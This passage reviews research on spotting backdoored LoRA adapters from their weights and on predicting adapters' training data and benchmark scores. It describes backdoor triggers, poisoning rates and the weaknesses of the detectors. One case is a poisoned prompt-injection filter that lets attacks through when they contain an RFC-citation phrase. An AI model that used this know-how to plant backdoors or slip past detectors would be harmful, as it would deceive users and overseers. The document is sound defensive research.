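To train PEFTGuard, Sun and colleagues made PADBench, a collection of 13,300 labelled adapters. It covers 36 settings, each a different combination of base model, dataset, attack and fine-tuning method. Most settings have 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters. They trained each adapter on a random sample of its setting's dataset, and poisoned 5 per cent of the training examples for the backdoored ones. Because clean and backdoored adapters in the same setting learn the same task, a classifier cannot score well just by recognising the task.

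One dataset consists of film reviews and another of news stories. The attacker wants the model to call every triggered review "positive" and file every triggered story under "World". Sun and colleagues used four kinds of trigger. RIPPLES inserts a rare string such as "cf" or "mb" at a random place in the text, and InsertSent inserts a fixed sentence about watching a 3D film with friends. Syntactic rewrites the text to fit a set grammatical template, and StyleBkd rewrites it in the style of the Bible, so neither depends on any particular word. The backdoors worked on 93 to 99.8 per cent of triggered inputs. On ordinary inputs, the backdoored adapters' average accuracy was within one percentage point of that of the clean adapters.

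PADBench is less varied than its size suggests. According to its inventory, 8,300 of the 13,300 adapters belong to settings built on one dataset of instructions, in which a sentence mentioning Manchester United makes the model write something toxic. Most of the adapters also have rank 256, whereas the most common rank that Africa and colleagues found among image adapters on a large hub was 16.

PEFTGuard takes as input the multiplied-out query and value updates of every layer. Sun and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each setting, normally with 360 adapters for training, 40 for validation and 100 for testing, and averaged the results of three training runs. On Llama-2-7B, accuracy ranged from 98.3 to 100 per cent across 11 combinations of dataset and attack. It was lowest for sentences inserted into news stories. Accuracy was also at least 98 per cent on six other language models,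 four variants of LoRA, an image classifier and a model that answers questions about pictures.

The classifier needs few training examples. With 100 training adapters from the Manchester United dataset, it classified 97 per cent of the test adapters correctly, with an AUC of 0.995, and with 200 it classified all of them correctly. Because the input is so large, a classifier could separate 100 training examples in countless ways that would fail on new ones. Its success on new ones suggests that poisoning makes a large and simple difference to the weights compared with the ordinary variation between training runs, at least when everything else is the same. A plot of the query updates on RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, also supports this. Sun and colleagues reduced each layer's updates to two dimensions, and the clean and backdoored adapters formed partly separate groups in every layer.

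Sun and colleagues also compared PEFTGuard with four older detectors. On a film-review classifier built on RoBERTa, with an inserted sentence as the trigger, two of the four did no better than guessing. PICCOLO, which searches for words that the model reacts to unusually strongly, reached 76 per cent accuracy. MNTD, Xu and colleagues' method, which classifies a model by its outputs on learned inputs, reached 88 per cent, and PEFTGuard reached about 99 per cent. On the Manchester United task, where the model generates free text, MNTD was the only one of the four that could be used. Sun and colleagues gave it the activations of the model's last layer instead of class probabilities. Its accuracy was 51 per cent, with an AUC of 0.510.

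This comparison favours PEFTGuard somewhat, because its training adapters had the same trigger and target output as its test adapters. A trigger search like PICCOLO's starts without knowing either. MNTD's failure is more informative, since MNTD also learns from labelled models. Apparently its learned inputs were not close enough to the trigger to make the activations of clean and backdoored adapters visibly different, although their weights clearly differed.

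One of the paper's smaller experiments hints at the difference. PEFTGuard uses a convolution to shrink its input. Sun and colleagues replaced it with a layer that shrinks the input by averaging blocks of entries, and tested this version on news stories with an inserted sentence. Accuracy fell from 98.3 to 50 per cent with averaging, but only to 89.3 per cent when the layer kept the largest entry of each block instead.

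A weight update has both positive and negative entries, which can cancel when averaged. The blocks $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and $(3,-3,1,-1)$ both average zero, but their largest entries are 1 and 3. If poisoning mainly makes some entries larger in both directions, averaging would erase most of the evidence and taking the maximum would keep some of it, which matches the results. Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation. With averaging, accuracy fell to exactly 50 per cent on a balanced test set, but the AUC was still 0.742. The classifier probably put every adapter in the same class, even though its scores still ranked backdoored adapters above clean ones more often than not.

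The exact convolutional design matters less. Two other designs, one with more convolutional layers and one with shortcut connections between layers, reached 96.3 and 98 per cent.

### Twenty statistics from one layer

PEFTGuard makes no assumption about what a backdoor looks like. In *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) expect a backdoor to dominate the update and concentrate it in a few directions. They reason that a backdoor simply maps one trigger to one response, whereas an ordinary task such as answering questions calls for many different adjustments.

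They measure this with five statistics of an update $\Delta W$ with singular values $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots\ge\sigma_r$, which a cheap decomposition of the factors provides. Two of them measure size. One is the leading singular value $\sigma_1$, and the other is the Frobenius norm,

$$\lVert\Delta W\rVert_F=\sqrt{\sum_k\sigma_k^2},$$

which is also the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Two more measure concentration. Divide each singular value by the total to get its share, $p_k=\sigma_k/\sum_j\sigma_j$. The top share is $p_1$, and the entropy is

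$$H=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k.$$

Entropy is zero when one direction does everything and highest when all directions are equally strong.

Take an update with singular values 3 and 1 and another with 2 and 2. The totals are equal, but the top share is 0.75 in the first update and 0.50 in the second. The first has entropy

$$-(0.75\log 0.75+0.25\log 0.25)\approx 0.56,$$

and the second has $\log 2\approx 0.69$. On the hypothesis, the update with 3 and 1 looks more like a backdoor. Doubling every entry of an update doubles its norm and its leading singular value but leaves the top share and the entropy as they were, so a large update is not necessarily a concentrated one.

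The fifth statistic, kurtosis, uses the entries of $\Delta W$ directly. It is the average fourth power of their deviations from the mean, divided by the square of their variance. It is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest. For example, kurtosis is 1 for the entries $(1,1,-1,-1)$ and 2 for $(2,0,0,-2)$. Like the measures of concentration, it does not depend on the overall size of the update.

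In the first version of the detector, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues added the updates of the query, key, value and output matrices together and computed the five statistics on the sum. On a test set of 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for Llama-3.2-3B, this version correctly classified 49 of the clean ones and 48 of the backdoored ones, an accuracy of 97 per cent. The abstract of *Weight Space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* gives the false positive rate as less than 2 per cent, but misclassifying one of 50 clean adapters is a rate of exactly 2 per cent.

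The worked example in this version is a backdoored adapter with a leading singular value of 8.5, a top share of 0.92 and a norm of 12.3. If 8.5 is 92 per cent of the sum of the singular values, the others add up to about 0.74, and the norm cannot be more than 8.54. No single matrix can have all three values, so the example presumably illustrates the calculation and does not come from a real adapter.

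Adding the four updates also loses information, because entries with opposite signs cancel and the matrices have different functions in the model. In the later version, *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compute the five statistics for each matrix separately, which gives 20 numbers per adapter. Their detectors for three base models, one each from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, classified every test adapter correctly.

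This result is hard to interpret because every adapter changes only layer 21 of the base model, and the detector reads that same layer. Adapters on hubs commonly change many layers. When an adapter has only four matrices of rank 16, the backdoor and the ordinary task have to share them, and the trace of the backdoor in each matrix is likely to be stronger than if training could spread it over the whole model. A detector that reads layer 21 would also have no changes to examine if an attacker trained every layer except that one.

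Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues based their choice of layer on a comparison of several layers and ranks. Their score averages four measures of how far apart clean and backdoored adapters are, each rescaled so that the worst tested combination gets 0 and the best gets 1. At rank 16, the score was 0.27 in layer 3, 0.07 in layer 9, 0.79 in layer 21 and 0.74 in layer 27. In layer 21, it was 0.61 at rank 8 and 0.75 at rank 32. They had argued in the paper's first version that a rank above 16 would dilute the backdoor's trace, but these figures show only slight dilution. The layer matters much more, so the perfect detection scores apply to a layer where clean and backdoored adapters are relatively easy to tell apart.

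The other difficulty is the training data. The clean adapters were trained on eight datasets covering instructions, arithmetic, reading comprehension, code and other tasks, but the description of the experiments omits the datasets used for the backdoored ones. If those adapters were trained on only one or two of the eight, or on a ninth, a classifier could separate the groups by recognising the data, without detecting the backdoor. An adapter trained on arithmetic problems may well have a more concentrated update than one trained on general instructions, poisoned or not. PADBench rules this out by building clean and backdoored adapters on the same data. The 20 statistics may work just as well on matched data, but a perfect score without that control is weaker evidence than PEFTGuard's 98 per cent.

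### The spread of update sizes

Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, ran a much smaller experiment with even tighter control over the training data. Lelle trained adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small language model, into a security filter. The filter labels each prompt as either benign or a prompt injection, which is an attempt to slip unauthorised instructions into an AI system. To plant the backdoor, Lelle added the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" to the start of some injections in the training data and labelled them benign. (RFCs are the numbered documents that describe internet standards.) Anyone who knows the phrase can then get an attack past the filter.

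Lelle added these poisoned examples to a fixed set of 546 clean ones. With 10 poisoned examples, the trigger worked on 1.7 per cent of injections, no more often than with none. With 25, it worked on all of them. Over three training runs at each count from 15 to 24, the attack success rate averaged 31 per cent at 15 examples, 73 per cent at 20 and 94 per cent at 24. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed around 95 per cent throughout.

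The backdoor responded to more than the exact phrase. With 50 poisoned examples, prompts that cited other RFCs and section numbers got through 96 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for prompts that cited other standards in the same format. A tester who tried a wide range of technical citations but left out RFCs could therefore miss most of the effect.

The adapters change seven matrices in each of 28 layers, four in the attention mechanism and three in the feed-forward block, for a total of 196. For matrix $m$, with $d_m$ rows and $k_m$ columns, Lelle computes

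$$s_m=\frac{\lVert\Delta W_m\rVert_F}{\sqrt{d_m k_m}},$$

which is the typical (root-mean-square) size of an entry in its update. The detector's only input is the standard deviation of the 196 values of $s_m$. It measures how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes over the model, and takes less than a second to compute on an ordinary processor.

Lelle computed this statistic for four clean adapters and the 30 backdoored ones with 15 to 24 poisoned examples. The clean adapters had values from 1.024 to 1.052 (in units of $10^{-4}$), and the backdoored ones from 1.062 to 1.119. The ranges do not overlap, so the AUC is 1.000. If poisoning had no effect, the four clean adapters would have the four lowest values with probability 1 in 46,376. This was the best of the 19 statistics Lelle tried, but the result is still unlikely to be due to chance after allowing for that.

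However, the margin is thin. In the published ranges, the gap between the groups is 0.010, while the clean adapters differ by up to 0.028. The gap is therefore about a third of the spread among the clean adapters, not about ten times the spread, as Lelle describes it. Lelle also chose the statistic and set the threshold on the same 34 adapters, without a separate test set, and four clean adapters are too few to estimate the false positive rate reliably.

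The spread widens because some updates grow more than others. On average, the entries of the feed-forward updates were 1.9 to 2.9 per cent larger in the backdoored adapters, compared with 0.4 to 1.4 per cent for the attention updates. The "gate" and "up" matrices, two of the three feed-forward types, already had the largest updates in clean adapters, and their updates also grew the most, which moved them further from the rest.

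Growth in a matrix does not prove that the backdoor operates there, so Lelle ran a backdoored adapter and replaced the outputs of one type of matrix, four layers at a time, with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the outputs of "down", the last matrix of the feed-forward block, in layers 18 to 21 cut the attack success rate from 73 to 3 per cent. The lowest rate was 10 per cent for "gate" and 47 per cent for the attention value matrix. The matrix that grew most was therefore not the one with the most influence, and a detector that looks for unusually large updates may find a side effect of the backdoor more easily than the backdoor itself.

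This test used only one backdoored and one clean adapter, but it raises a problem for the other two detectors, PEFTGuard and the 20 statistics, which use only attention matrices. That was enough in their own experiments, where the adapters changed nothing else. Many adapters also change the feed-forward block, and if a backdoor in one of these adapters works as it does in Lelle's example, most of it would be in weights that neither detector examines.

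### Do backdoors concentrate the update?

The three detectors differ in almost every part of their design.

| Detector | Weights it reads | Numbers per adapter | Clean and backdoored adapters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEFTGuard, by Sun and colleagues | Query and value updates in all layers | 1.07 billion on Llama-2-7B | 250 and 250 in most settings, a fifth of them for testing | 98 to 100% accuracy |
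| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, later version | Four attention updates in layer 21 | 20 | 400 and 100 for calibration, 50 and 50 for testing | 100% accuracy on three base models |
| Lelle | Attention and feed-forward updates in all layers | 1 | 4 and 30, with no separate test set | AUC of 1.000 |

Successful detection does not settle whether backdoors concentrate the update, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues propose. Their 20 statistics together separate backdoored adapters from clean ones, but only some of them measure concentration. The most informative statistic also differs between Llama, Qwen and Gemma, whereas the top share and the entropy should stand out on every base model if a single simple mapping dominated every backdoored update. The two measures of size, which should also rise under this hypothesis, are the least informative.

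The coefficients in the first version are a poor guide to which property of the weights matters, although they look more favourable. Out of a total of 1, kurtosis received 0.452, the top share 0.353 and entropy only 0.042, even though entropy measures nearly the same thing as the top share. When two inputs carry much the same information, logistic regression can give a large coefficient to either one and a small coefficient to the other.

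Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also examined which tokens (words or pieces of words) the strongest direction favours. They took the leading singular vector of the update to the output matrix in layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B, listed the 20 tokens it favours most, and recorded the position of the first one related to "HACKED", the attacker's chosen output. If the list had no such token, they recorded 21. The average was 21 for clean adapters, 20.35 for adapters with 1 per cent of their training data poisoned, 9.59 at 3 per cent and 4.75 at 5 per cent.

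The strongest direction often points towards the attacker's word at a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, as the hypothesis would suggest, but almost never at 1 per cent. An average of 20.35 would result if roughly one adapter in 30 had the word at the top of its list and the others did not list it. The detector made no mistakes on its test set, which presumably included adapters poisoned at 1 per cent, so it must recognise those from something else. The hypothesis could still be true, because an update might be concentrated in a direction that responds to the trigger, while later layers produce the word. But the test does not support it at low poisoning rates, which a careful attacker would prefer.

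Lelle tested the same idea and considers it "decisively rejected". Statistics that compare the largest singular value with the others had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64, not much better than guessing, while the best measures of size were nearly perfect. But the verdict is too strong for Lelle's own results, because average entropy in the feed-forward updates had an AUC of 0.917 and was lower in the backdoored adapters, as Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would predict. The poisoned updates seem to have been spread slightly less evenly across directions, without one direction dominating. This weaker form of the hypothesis fits both sets of experiments better than the original or its outright rejection.

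Size was the best signal for Lelle and the worst for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, probably because Lelle's clean adapters were more alike. They share one dataset, one rank and 200 training steps, and differ only in their random starting point and the order of their training data, so a 1 to 3 per cent increase in size is detectable. The clean adapters used by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues were trained on eight different datasets and probably differ in size by much more than that, which would hide the effect. Measures of shape such as kurtosis and the top share ignore overall size, so they may work better on such varied adapters.

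If this is right, Lelle's threshold would help little on a public hub, where uploaders choose their own data, learning rate and number of steps. It could still help someone who knows how an adapter was trained, such as a company that orders one from a contractor and can train a few clean versions for comparison.

### Poisoned training without a working backdoor

These detectors flag some adapters that have no working backdoor. PADBench includes AdaLoRA, a LoRA variant that adjusts the rank during training. On the Manchester United dataset, AdaLoRA backdoors succeeded on only 11 per cent of triggered inputs, but Sun and colleagues trained a classifier that recognised the poisoned AdaLoRA adapters with 100 per cent accuracy.

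Lelle's results are similar. The three adapters trained on 3, 5 and 10 poisoned examples did not respond to the trigger, but their values were 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113, all above the highest clean value of 1.052. The adapters trained on 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked most of the time, averaged only 1.085. The statistic therefore indicates that an adapter was trained on poisoned data, but it is a poor measure of how well the attack worked.

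A hub might want to flag failed backdoors too, since an uploader who tried to plant one cannot be trusted. But poisoned data can resemble innocent mistakes. Lelle's poisoned examples are injections with the wrong label, and an honest dataset of several hundred prompts could easily contain 10 or 20 wrong labels. A model trained on it would also have to fit those exceptions, and its updates may grow in the same way. Testing this would require training clean adapters with the same number of mislabelled examples and no trigger, and others with the trigger phrase and correct labels. Neither PADBench nor Lelle's cohort includes such adapters, so their results cannot show whether the detectors would flag an adapter trained on honest but carelessly labelled data.

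## Predicting an adapter's training data and task performance

Besides checking for backdoors, classifiers could help a hub with thousands of poorly documented adapters by predicting what data each one was trained on and how well it works. Researchers have trained classifiers to predict both from the weights, often with high scores, but these scores are easy to overinterpret. Identifying the training data means, for example, recognising from the weights that the training images showed dogs. Predicting a benchmark score means estimating an average over a fixed list of test questions or prompts. The experiments show that classifiers can often identify the training data of image adapters and, under narrow conditions, predict benchmark scores. None of them tests whether a classifier can predict what an adapter will do with an input that nobody thought to test, which matters most for safety.

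### Early work on small networks

Unterthiner, Keysers and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights*, trained about 120,000 small image classifiers on four standard datasets. Each had 4,970 weights and randomly drawn training settings. For each of the four layers, they computed the mean, the variance and five percentiles of the connection weights, and did the same for the bias terms, which gave 56 numbers per network. From these numbers, an ensemble of decision trees predicted the accuracy of new networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs with an $R^2$ of 0.984. ($R^2$ is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than the average.)

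The score is high partly because the networks varied widely in accuracy. The best reached 56 per cent, but the most common result was around 10 per cent, which is what guessing among ten classes would give. Much of the task was therefore to separate networks that had learned something from those that had not.

Unterthiner and colleagues also trained only one network per combination of settings, because networks that differ only in their random seed are nearly copies of each other. In another group's collection, with three seeds per combination, the gap between training and test accuracy varied about a hundred times less within a combination than across the whole collection. If near-copies appear in both the classifier's training and test sets, it can score well by recognising the combination, which is also a risk when classifying adapters.

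In *Classifying the classifier* (2020), Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues predicted a network's training set-up instead of its accuracy. They trained 16,000 networks with different datasets, architectures and optimisation methods, saved 320,000 snapshots of the weights, and trained classifiers to recognise properties of the set-up from a snapshot. *Hyper-Representations* (2024), a thesis, includes work from 2021 in which Schürholt, Kostadinov and Borth first trained an attention-based network on unlabelled weights to produce a general-purpose representation. This representation then outperformed earlier methods at predicting training settings, test accuracy and the gap between training and test accuracy.

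### What the training images showed

Putterman and colleagues made three collections of adapters. The first has 3,900 rank-4 adapters for Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, each trained on 21 photographs of one celebrity. The second has 2,046 rank-32 adapters for the same generator, two for each of the 1,023 ways to choose at least one of ten dissimilar classes of object. Each adapter was trained on one image per chosen class. The third has 2,000 rank-4 adapters for Qwen2 1.5B, a small language model, trained on school science questions from a benchmark called ARC. The questions come from 20 sources. One of these sources was in every adapter's training data, and a random selection of between 1 and 19 of the others was left out.

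The table gives results for five kinds of classifier. One is an ordinary network that takes the raw factors $A$ and $B$ as input, and the other four remove all or part of the factorisation ambiguity.

| Classifier | Celebrity attributes | Object classes | Number of classes | Text sources | Image quality ($R^2$) | Science accuracy ($R^2$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 72.4% | 49.6% | 20.9% | 51.6% | 0.33 | 0.11 |
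| Factors rotated to a template | 87.2% | 87.8% | 35.2% | 55.0% | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| Singular values | 77.3% | 65.6% | 73.1% | 55.1% | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Multiplied-out update | 89.1% | 88.9% | 31.6% | 62.5% | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| GL-net | 91.3% | 90.4% | 46.8% | 60.5% | 0.88 | 0.99 |

The first column covers five yes-or-no attributes of the celebrity, such as facial hair. The network given raw factors probably learned only which answer is more common for each attribute, because its accuracy was the same in every run and its error was as large on the training adapters as on new ones. On the object classes, it did no better than chance on new adapters, although it fitted the training adapters somewhat better. GL-net, whose output cannot depend on the factorisation, was right about 90 per cent of the time on both tasks.

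Singular values predicted the number of classes well but did poorly at predicting which classes were present. The two results are consistent. Someone who knew only the number of classes could answer "present" for all ten when the number is above five and "absent" for all ten when it is below, and would be right about 62 per cent of the time, close to the 65.6 per cent that the singular values achieved.

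GL-net seems to count classes by identifying each one separately and adding them up. With 90.4 per cent accuracy per class, it would get all ten right in about 36 per cent of cases. In another 10 per cent or so, the total would still be correct because a class it wrongly added would cancel one it wrongly left out. Putterman and colleagues calculated that this strategy should give an accuracy of 46.1 per cent, and GL-net reached 46.8 per cent.

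The object-class result may overstate how well GL-net recognises the contents of an image. The two adapters for each choice of classes share training settings and differ mainly in random seed, so a random split would leave most test adapters with a near-copy in the training set. If each class always contributed the same picture, the classifier could also be recognising ten particular pictures instead of ten kinds of object.

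W2T breaks each update into its singular components and processes them with a Transformer. Han and colleagues avoided testing it on near-copies of its training adapters. They trained one adapter for each of 10,177 celebrities and one for each of 11,788 bird photographs, and tested on a tenth of each collection, so every test adapter came from a person or photograph absent from the classifier's training set. Averaged over 40 celebrity attributes, W2T had an AUC of 0.896 and GL-net 0.895. On 312 bird attributes, W2T had 0.737 and GL-net 0.698. Three ordinary networks given the raw factors had AUCs between 0.48 and 0.61 across the two collections.

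On the celebrity collection, W2T's performance dropped sharply when Han and colleagues gave it raw factors, but much less when they removed either of its two Transformer stages. GL-net handles the ambiguity in an entirely different way and matches W2T on this collection, so removing the ambiguity is probably more important than how it is removed.

High accuracy on a single attribute can be misleading when one answer is rare. W2T was right 96.4 per cent of the time about whether a celebrity wears a necklace, compared with 89 per cent for the best of three systems that look at the photographs themselves. But the image systems judge individual photographs, whereas an adapter counts as positive only if the person wears a necklace in most of the 21 photographs. If few people do, always answering "no" would be right nearly every time. W2T's macro-F1 on the 40 attributes was only 0.50. This measure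 gives every attribute equal weight and penalises both missed positives and false alarms, so the low value suggests that W2T misses many of the rarer attributes. Its 98 per cent accuracy on whether the celebrity is male is better evidence of its ability, because neither answer is rare.

### What the training text contained

Training data is harder to predict for text adapters. In Putterman and colleagues' experiment with science questions, the best classifier correctly predicted whether a given source was in the training data 62.5 per cent of the time. They drew the number of omitted sources uniformly from 1 to 19, so always answering "omitted" would score 52.6 per cent. The network that used the raw factors scored slightly less than that.

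Even 62.5 per cent does not establish that the classifier recognises any source, because a classifier that could infer only the number of omitted sources, and gave the majority answer for all 19, would score 75 per cent. That number is probably hard to infer here, because the one source that every adapter trained on is also by far the largest, so leaving out others changes the amount of data little. The classifier using singular values, which were good for counting image classes, scored only 55 per cent. Some of the best classifier's advantage may therefore come from recognising sources, but the experiment can't separate that from inferring how many were omitted.

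Han and colleagues trained 20,000 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B on one short text each, then trained classifiers to predict which of 28 emotion labels the text had. W2T's AUC was 0.61, and the other four classifiers were between 0.48 and 0.52. One text may change the weights too little, or in ways that reflect its particular words more than its emotion. Adapters on hubs are usually trained on far more text, so this result is weak evidence about them, but it does show that a method that works on image adapters may not work on language adapters.

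### Probing a single weight matrix

Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues (2024), in *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts*, identify training classes from one weight matrix. Their method, ProbeX, learns a set of vectors called probes and passes each one through the matrix. If $X$ is the matrix and $u_l$ is one of the probes, the output is

$$y = T\sum_l M_l\,\sigma\!\left(V^\top X^\top u_l\right).$$

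The product $X^\top u_l$ is the matrix's response to the probe $u_l$. $V^\top$ maps the response to a shorter vector, and $\sigma$ sets negative entries to zero. Each probe has its own small matrix $M_l$, which multiplies the result, and $T$ turns the sum over probes into a score for each class. Training adjusts the probes, $V$, the $M_l$ and $T$ together. For an adapter, $X$ is the multiplied-out update $BA$, so the factorisation ambiguity does not arise.

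This design is meant to reduce the number of coefficients. A plain linear classifier needs one for every combination of weight and class, or 1.7 billion for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and 100 classes. ProbeX would need about 1.8 million if it used 100 probes, shortened each response to 100 numbers, and had each $M_l$ produce 100 numbers. Horwitz and colleagues report that training takes less than ten minutes on a small graphics card.

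One matrix is enough only if the models share a starting point. Horwitz and colleagues trained 500 small image classifiers from one lightly pretrained network and 500 from separate random starting points. Each model learned 25 of the same 50 classes, and a linear classifier had to predict which 25. Its accuracy was 84.4 per cent for the models with a shared starting point and 50.2 per cent, no better than guessing, for the others. Adding models from other starting points to the training set reduced accuracy on the first group, from 84.4 per cent with 350 models from one starting point to 68.6 per cent with 1,050 models from three.

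Adapters for one base model share an origin by definition, which makes them a favourable case for these classifiers. However, a hub would need a separate classifier for each base model. Horwitz and colleagues examined about 250,000 Hugging Face models whose origin was on record, and found that 20 families of models with a common ancestor included half of them, while 196 families included 70 per cent.

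They also released Model Jungle, a collection of 14,000 models that later papers use as a benchmark. According to *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), each model in the main task was trained on 50 random classes out of the 100 in CIFAR-100, and the classifier must identify those classes from the weights. Guessing scores 50 per cent. In *The Reference Matters* (2026), Shin, Lee and colleagues tested an enlarged ProbeX on four families of models, and it scored 89.9, 89.2, 77.0 and 69.9 per cent. The weight statistics that Unterthiner and colleagues had used scored 65.8 per cent on one family and between 50.5 and 52.4 per cent on the other three. The same kind of statistics had predicted the accuracy of small networks almost perfectly, so a representation that predicts performance well can contain almost no information about the classes in the training data.

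ProbeX can also match Stable Diffusion adapters to written descriptions. For this task it outputs a vector instead of a score per class. Training moves this vector towards the one that a language model produces for a description of the adapter's training images. A user can then classify adapters by typing the names of the categories. Horwitz and colleagues report 89.8 per cent accuracy.

Using text lets the classifier cover categories it never trained on. Shin and colleagues tested this with two collections of Stable Diffusion adapters. On the first, the enlarged ProbeX was right 97.9 per cent of the time for familiar categories and 93.3 per cent for new ones. On the second, it scored 32.2 per cent for familiar categories and 52.8 per cent for new ones. These last two percentages are not comparable, because new categories are unlikely to be easier to recognise and the test on them probably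 offered fewer to choose from. MVProbe, the method from *What Linear Probes Miss*, adds three further kinds of response from the same matrix and scored 98.0 and 97.1 per cent on the second collection. Shin and colleagues propose probing the weights relative to a learned reference, which improved the results slightly more. This is the best evidence so far that a classifier can recognise what an image adapter trained on when its own training set had no adapters for that category.

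### Finding models with similar training

A hub could also compare models with each other, or with a dataset. Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues (2026), in *WeightCLIP*, do the latter for complete small networks. One encoder turns pieces of a network's weights into vectors, and another turns a sample of images into a vector. Suppose $z$ is the vector for a piece of a network that trained on dataset $i$, and $e_1,\dots,e_n$ are the vectors for $n$ datasets. The main loss is

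$$-\log\frac{\exp\big(s(z,e_i)/\kappa\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp\big(s(z,e_j)/\kappa\big)},$$

where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\kappa$ is a constant. The loss is small when $z$ points in nearly the same direction as the vector for its own dataset and away from the others. WeightCLIP also learns to reconstruct the weights from their vectors, so the vectors have to keep other information about the network too.

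Asefaw and colleagues trained 100 networks on each of 20 image datasets and saved each network at five late stages of training. Assigning a network to the dataset of its nearest neighbours was correct 77 per cent of the time without the loss above and 98 per cent with it. Both figures would be too high if the neighbours included other stages of the same run, because these are nearly identical. In a separate test, the held-out network nearest to a sample of images had trained on the dataset the images came from in 95 per cent of cases.

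The method is less precise on new datasets. Asefaw and colleagues took six datasets that WeightCLIP had not trained on and retrieved the nearest networks from a collection of larger networks. The retrieved networks averaged 26.3 per cent accuracy, barely above the roughly 23 per cent expected from guessing, because their output labels belong to other datasets. After one pass through the new training data, they reached 55.6 per cent, compared with about 44 per cent for networks that started from scratch. WeightCLIP therefore found useful starting points, which is a much weaker result than identifying the networks' training data.

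Han and colleagues tried a similar search with language adapters. They trained W2T to predict accuracy on ARC-Easy, the easier of ARC's two question sets, then used its summary vectors, without further training, to compare adapters for other tasks. For each query adapter, they ranked 1,296 adapters from four tasks and counted those for the query's own task as correct. The score runs from 0 to 100 and gives more credit for correct adapters nearer the top of the first ten. About a quarter of the adapters came from each task, so a random order would score about 25.

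With queries trained on 64 examples, W2T averaged 65.7 and GL-net averaged 44.0. W2T's best score was 99.1 on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC questions and the task closest to the one it had trained on. It scored 88.0 on programming problems and 50.8 on general yes-or-no questions. On school mathematics it scored 25.0, the same as a random order, while directly comparing the raw weights scored 33.4. W2T's vectors therefore carry over to some new tasks but not all.

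### Predicting a benchmark score

For image adapters, Putterman and colleagues predicted the CLIP score, an automatic measure of how well generated images match their prompts. They computed it for each celebrity adapter on the same 33 prompts, which takes 660 runs of the image network per adapter. GL-net predicts it in a single pass over the weights. It correctly ranks two randomly chosen adapters by CLIP score about 85 per cent of the time, compared with about 61 per cent for the network that takes the raw factors as input.

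Predictions were even more accurate for language adapters, and singular values alone were nearly as good as the full update. Singular values predicted accuracy on ARC-Challenge with an $R^2$ of 0.983, compared with 0.987 for GL-net. They predicted the loss on held-out training questions, which measures how well the adapter fits its task, with an $R^2$ of 0.999. Singular values measure the strength of an adapter's changes, which is probably enough here because the learning rate varied by a factor of 100 between adapters. Some adapters hardly changed the model and others changed it a great deal, and that difference largely determines the score among adapters trained on similar questions.

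Han and colleagues trained all 10,000 of their ARC-Easy adapters on the same data, varying only the training settings and random seeds. W2T's predictions of test accuracy were off by 0.32 percentage points on average, compared with 0.43 for GL-net and 1.29 for an ordinary network on raw factors. W2T could have achieved this by estimating the learning rate and length of training, without detecting anything about what the adapter had learned. A useful control would be to predict accuracy from the training settings alone, then measure how much adding the weights improves the prediction.

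A few failed runs with very low accuracy can raise the ordinary correlation between predicted and true accuracies, even if the predictor orders the remaining adapters poorly. Han and colleagues tested a Transformer that takes an adapter's raw factors as input. Its predictions had an ordinary correlation of 0.92 with the true accuracies, but a rank correlation of only 0.71. For W2T the two correlations were 0.99 and 0.95, so it ordered the successful runs well too.

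These results would help someone choose among many training runs on the same task. They are weaker evidence that a classifier could judge an adapter from an unknown source. An adapter trained on wrong answers to the same questions, with the same settings, might have very similar singular values but a much lower score. Neither collection contains such adapters.

### How new the test adapters were

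All of these experiments test on held-out models, but the models are new in different respects.

| Test | Familiar from the classifier's training | New |
|---|---|---|
| Object classes (Putterman and colleagues) | The ten classes and all training settings | The training run, and at most the combination of classes |
| ARC-Easy accuracy (Han and colleagues) | The training data and the benchmark | The training settings and the random seed |
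| CIFAR-100 classes (Horwitz and colleagues) | The 100 classes | The combination of 50 classes |
| Celebrity attributes (Han and colleagues) | The 40 attributes | The person |
| Held-out image categories (Shin and colleagues) | The base model | The category |
| Adapter search (Han and colleagues) | The base model | The task |
| Search with new datasets (Asefaw and colleagues) | The network architecture | The dataset |

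Adapters uploaded to a hub are more like those in the last three rows, because their makers use data that is new to the hub. In those rows, results are good for image categories, uneven for language tasks and modest for whole datasets. The most impressive benchmark predictions are in the ARC-Easy row, where the test adapters differ from the training adapters only in their settings and seeds.

### Behaviour on unforeseen inputs

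Even a perfect prediction of an adapter's training data or benchmark score would leave much of its behaviour unknown. In PADBench, the collection used for PEFTGuard, the backdoored adapters were about as accurate on ordinary inputs as the clean ones. A predictor of benchmark scores would correctly predict similar scores for both groups, because the benchmark contains no backdoor triggers.

The training data is a better but still unreliable clue to an adapter's behaviour. PEFTGuard detected the poisoned AdaLoRA adapters even though their backdoors rarely worked. A classifier can therefore correctly identify an adapter as trained on harmful data and still predict its behaviour poorly. An adapter can also pick up a harmful tendency from data that looks harmless.

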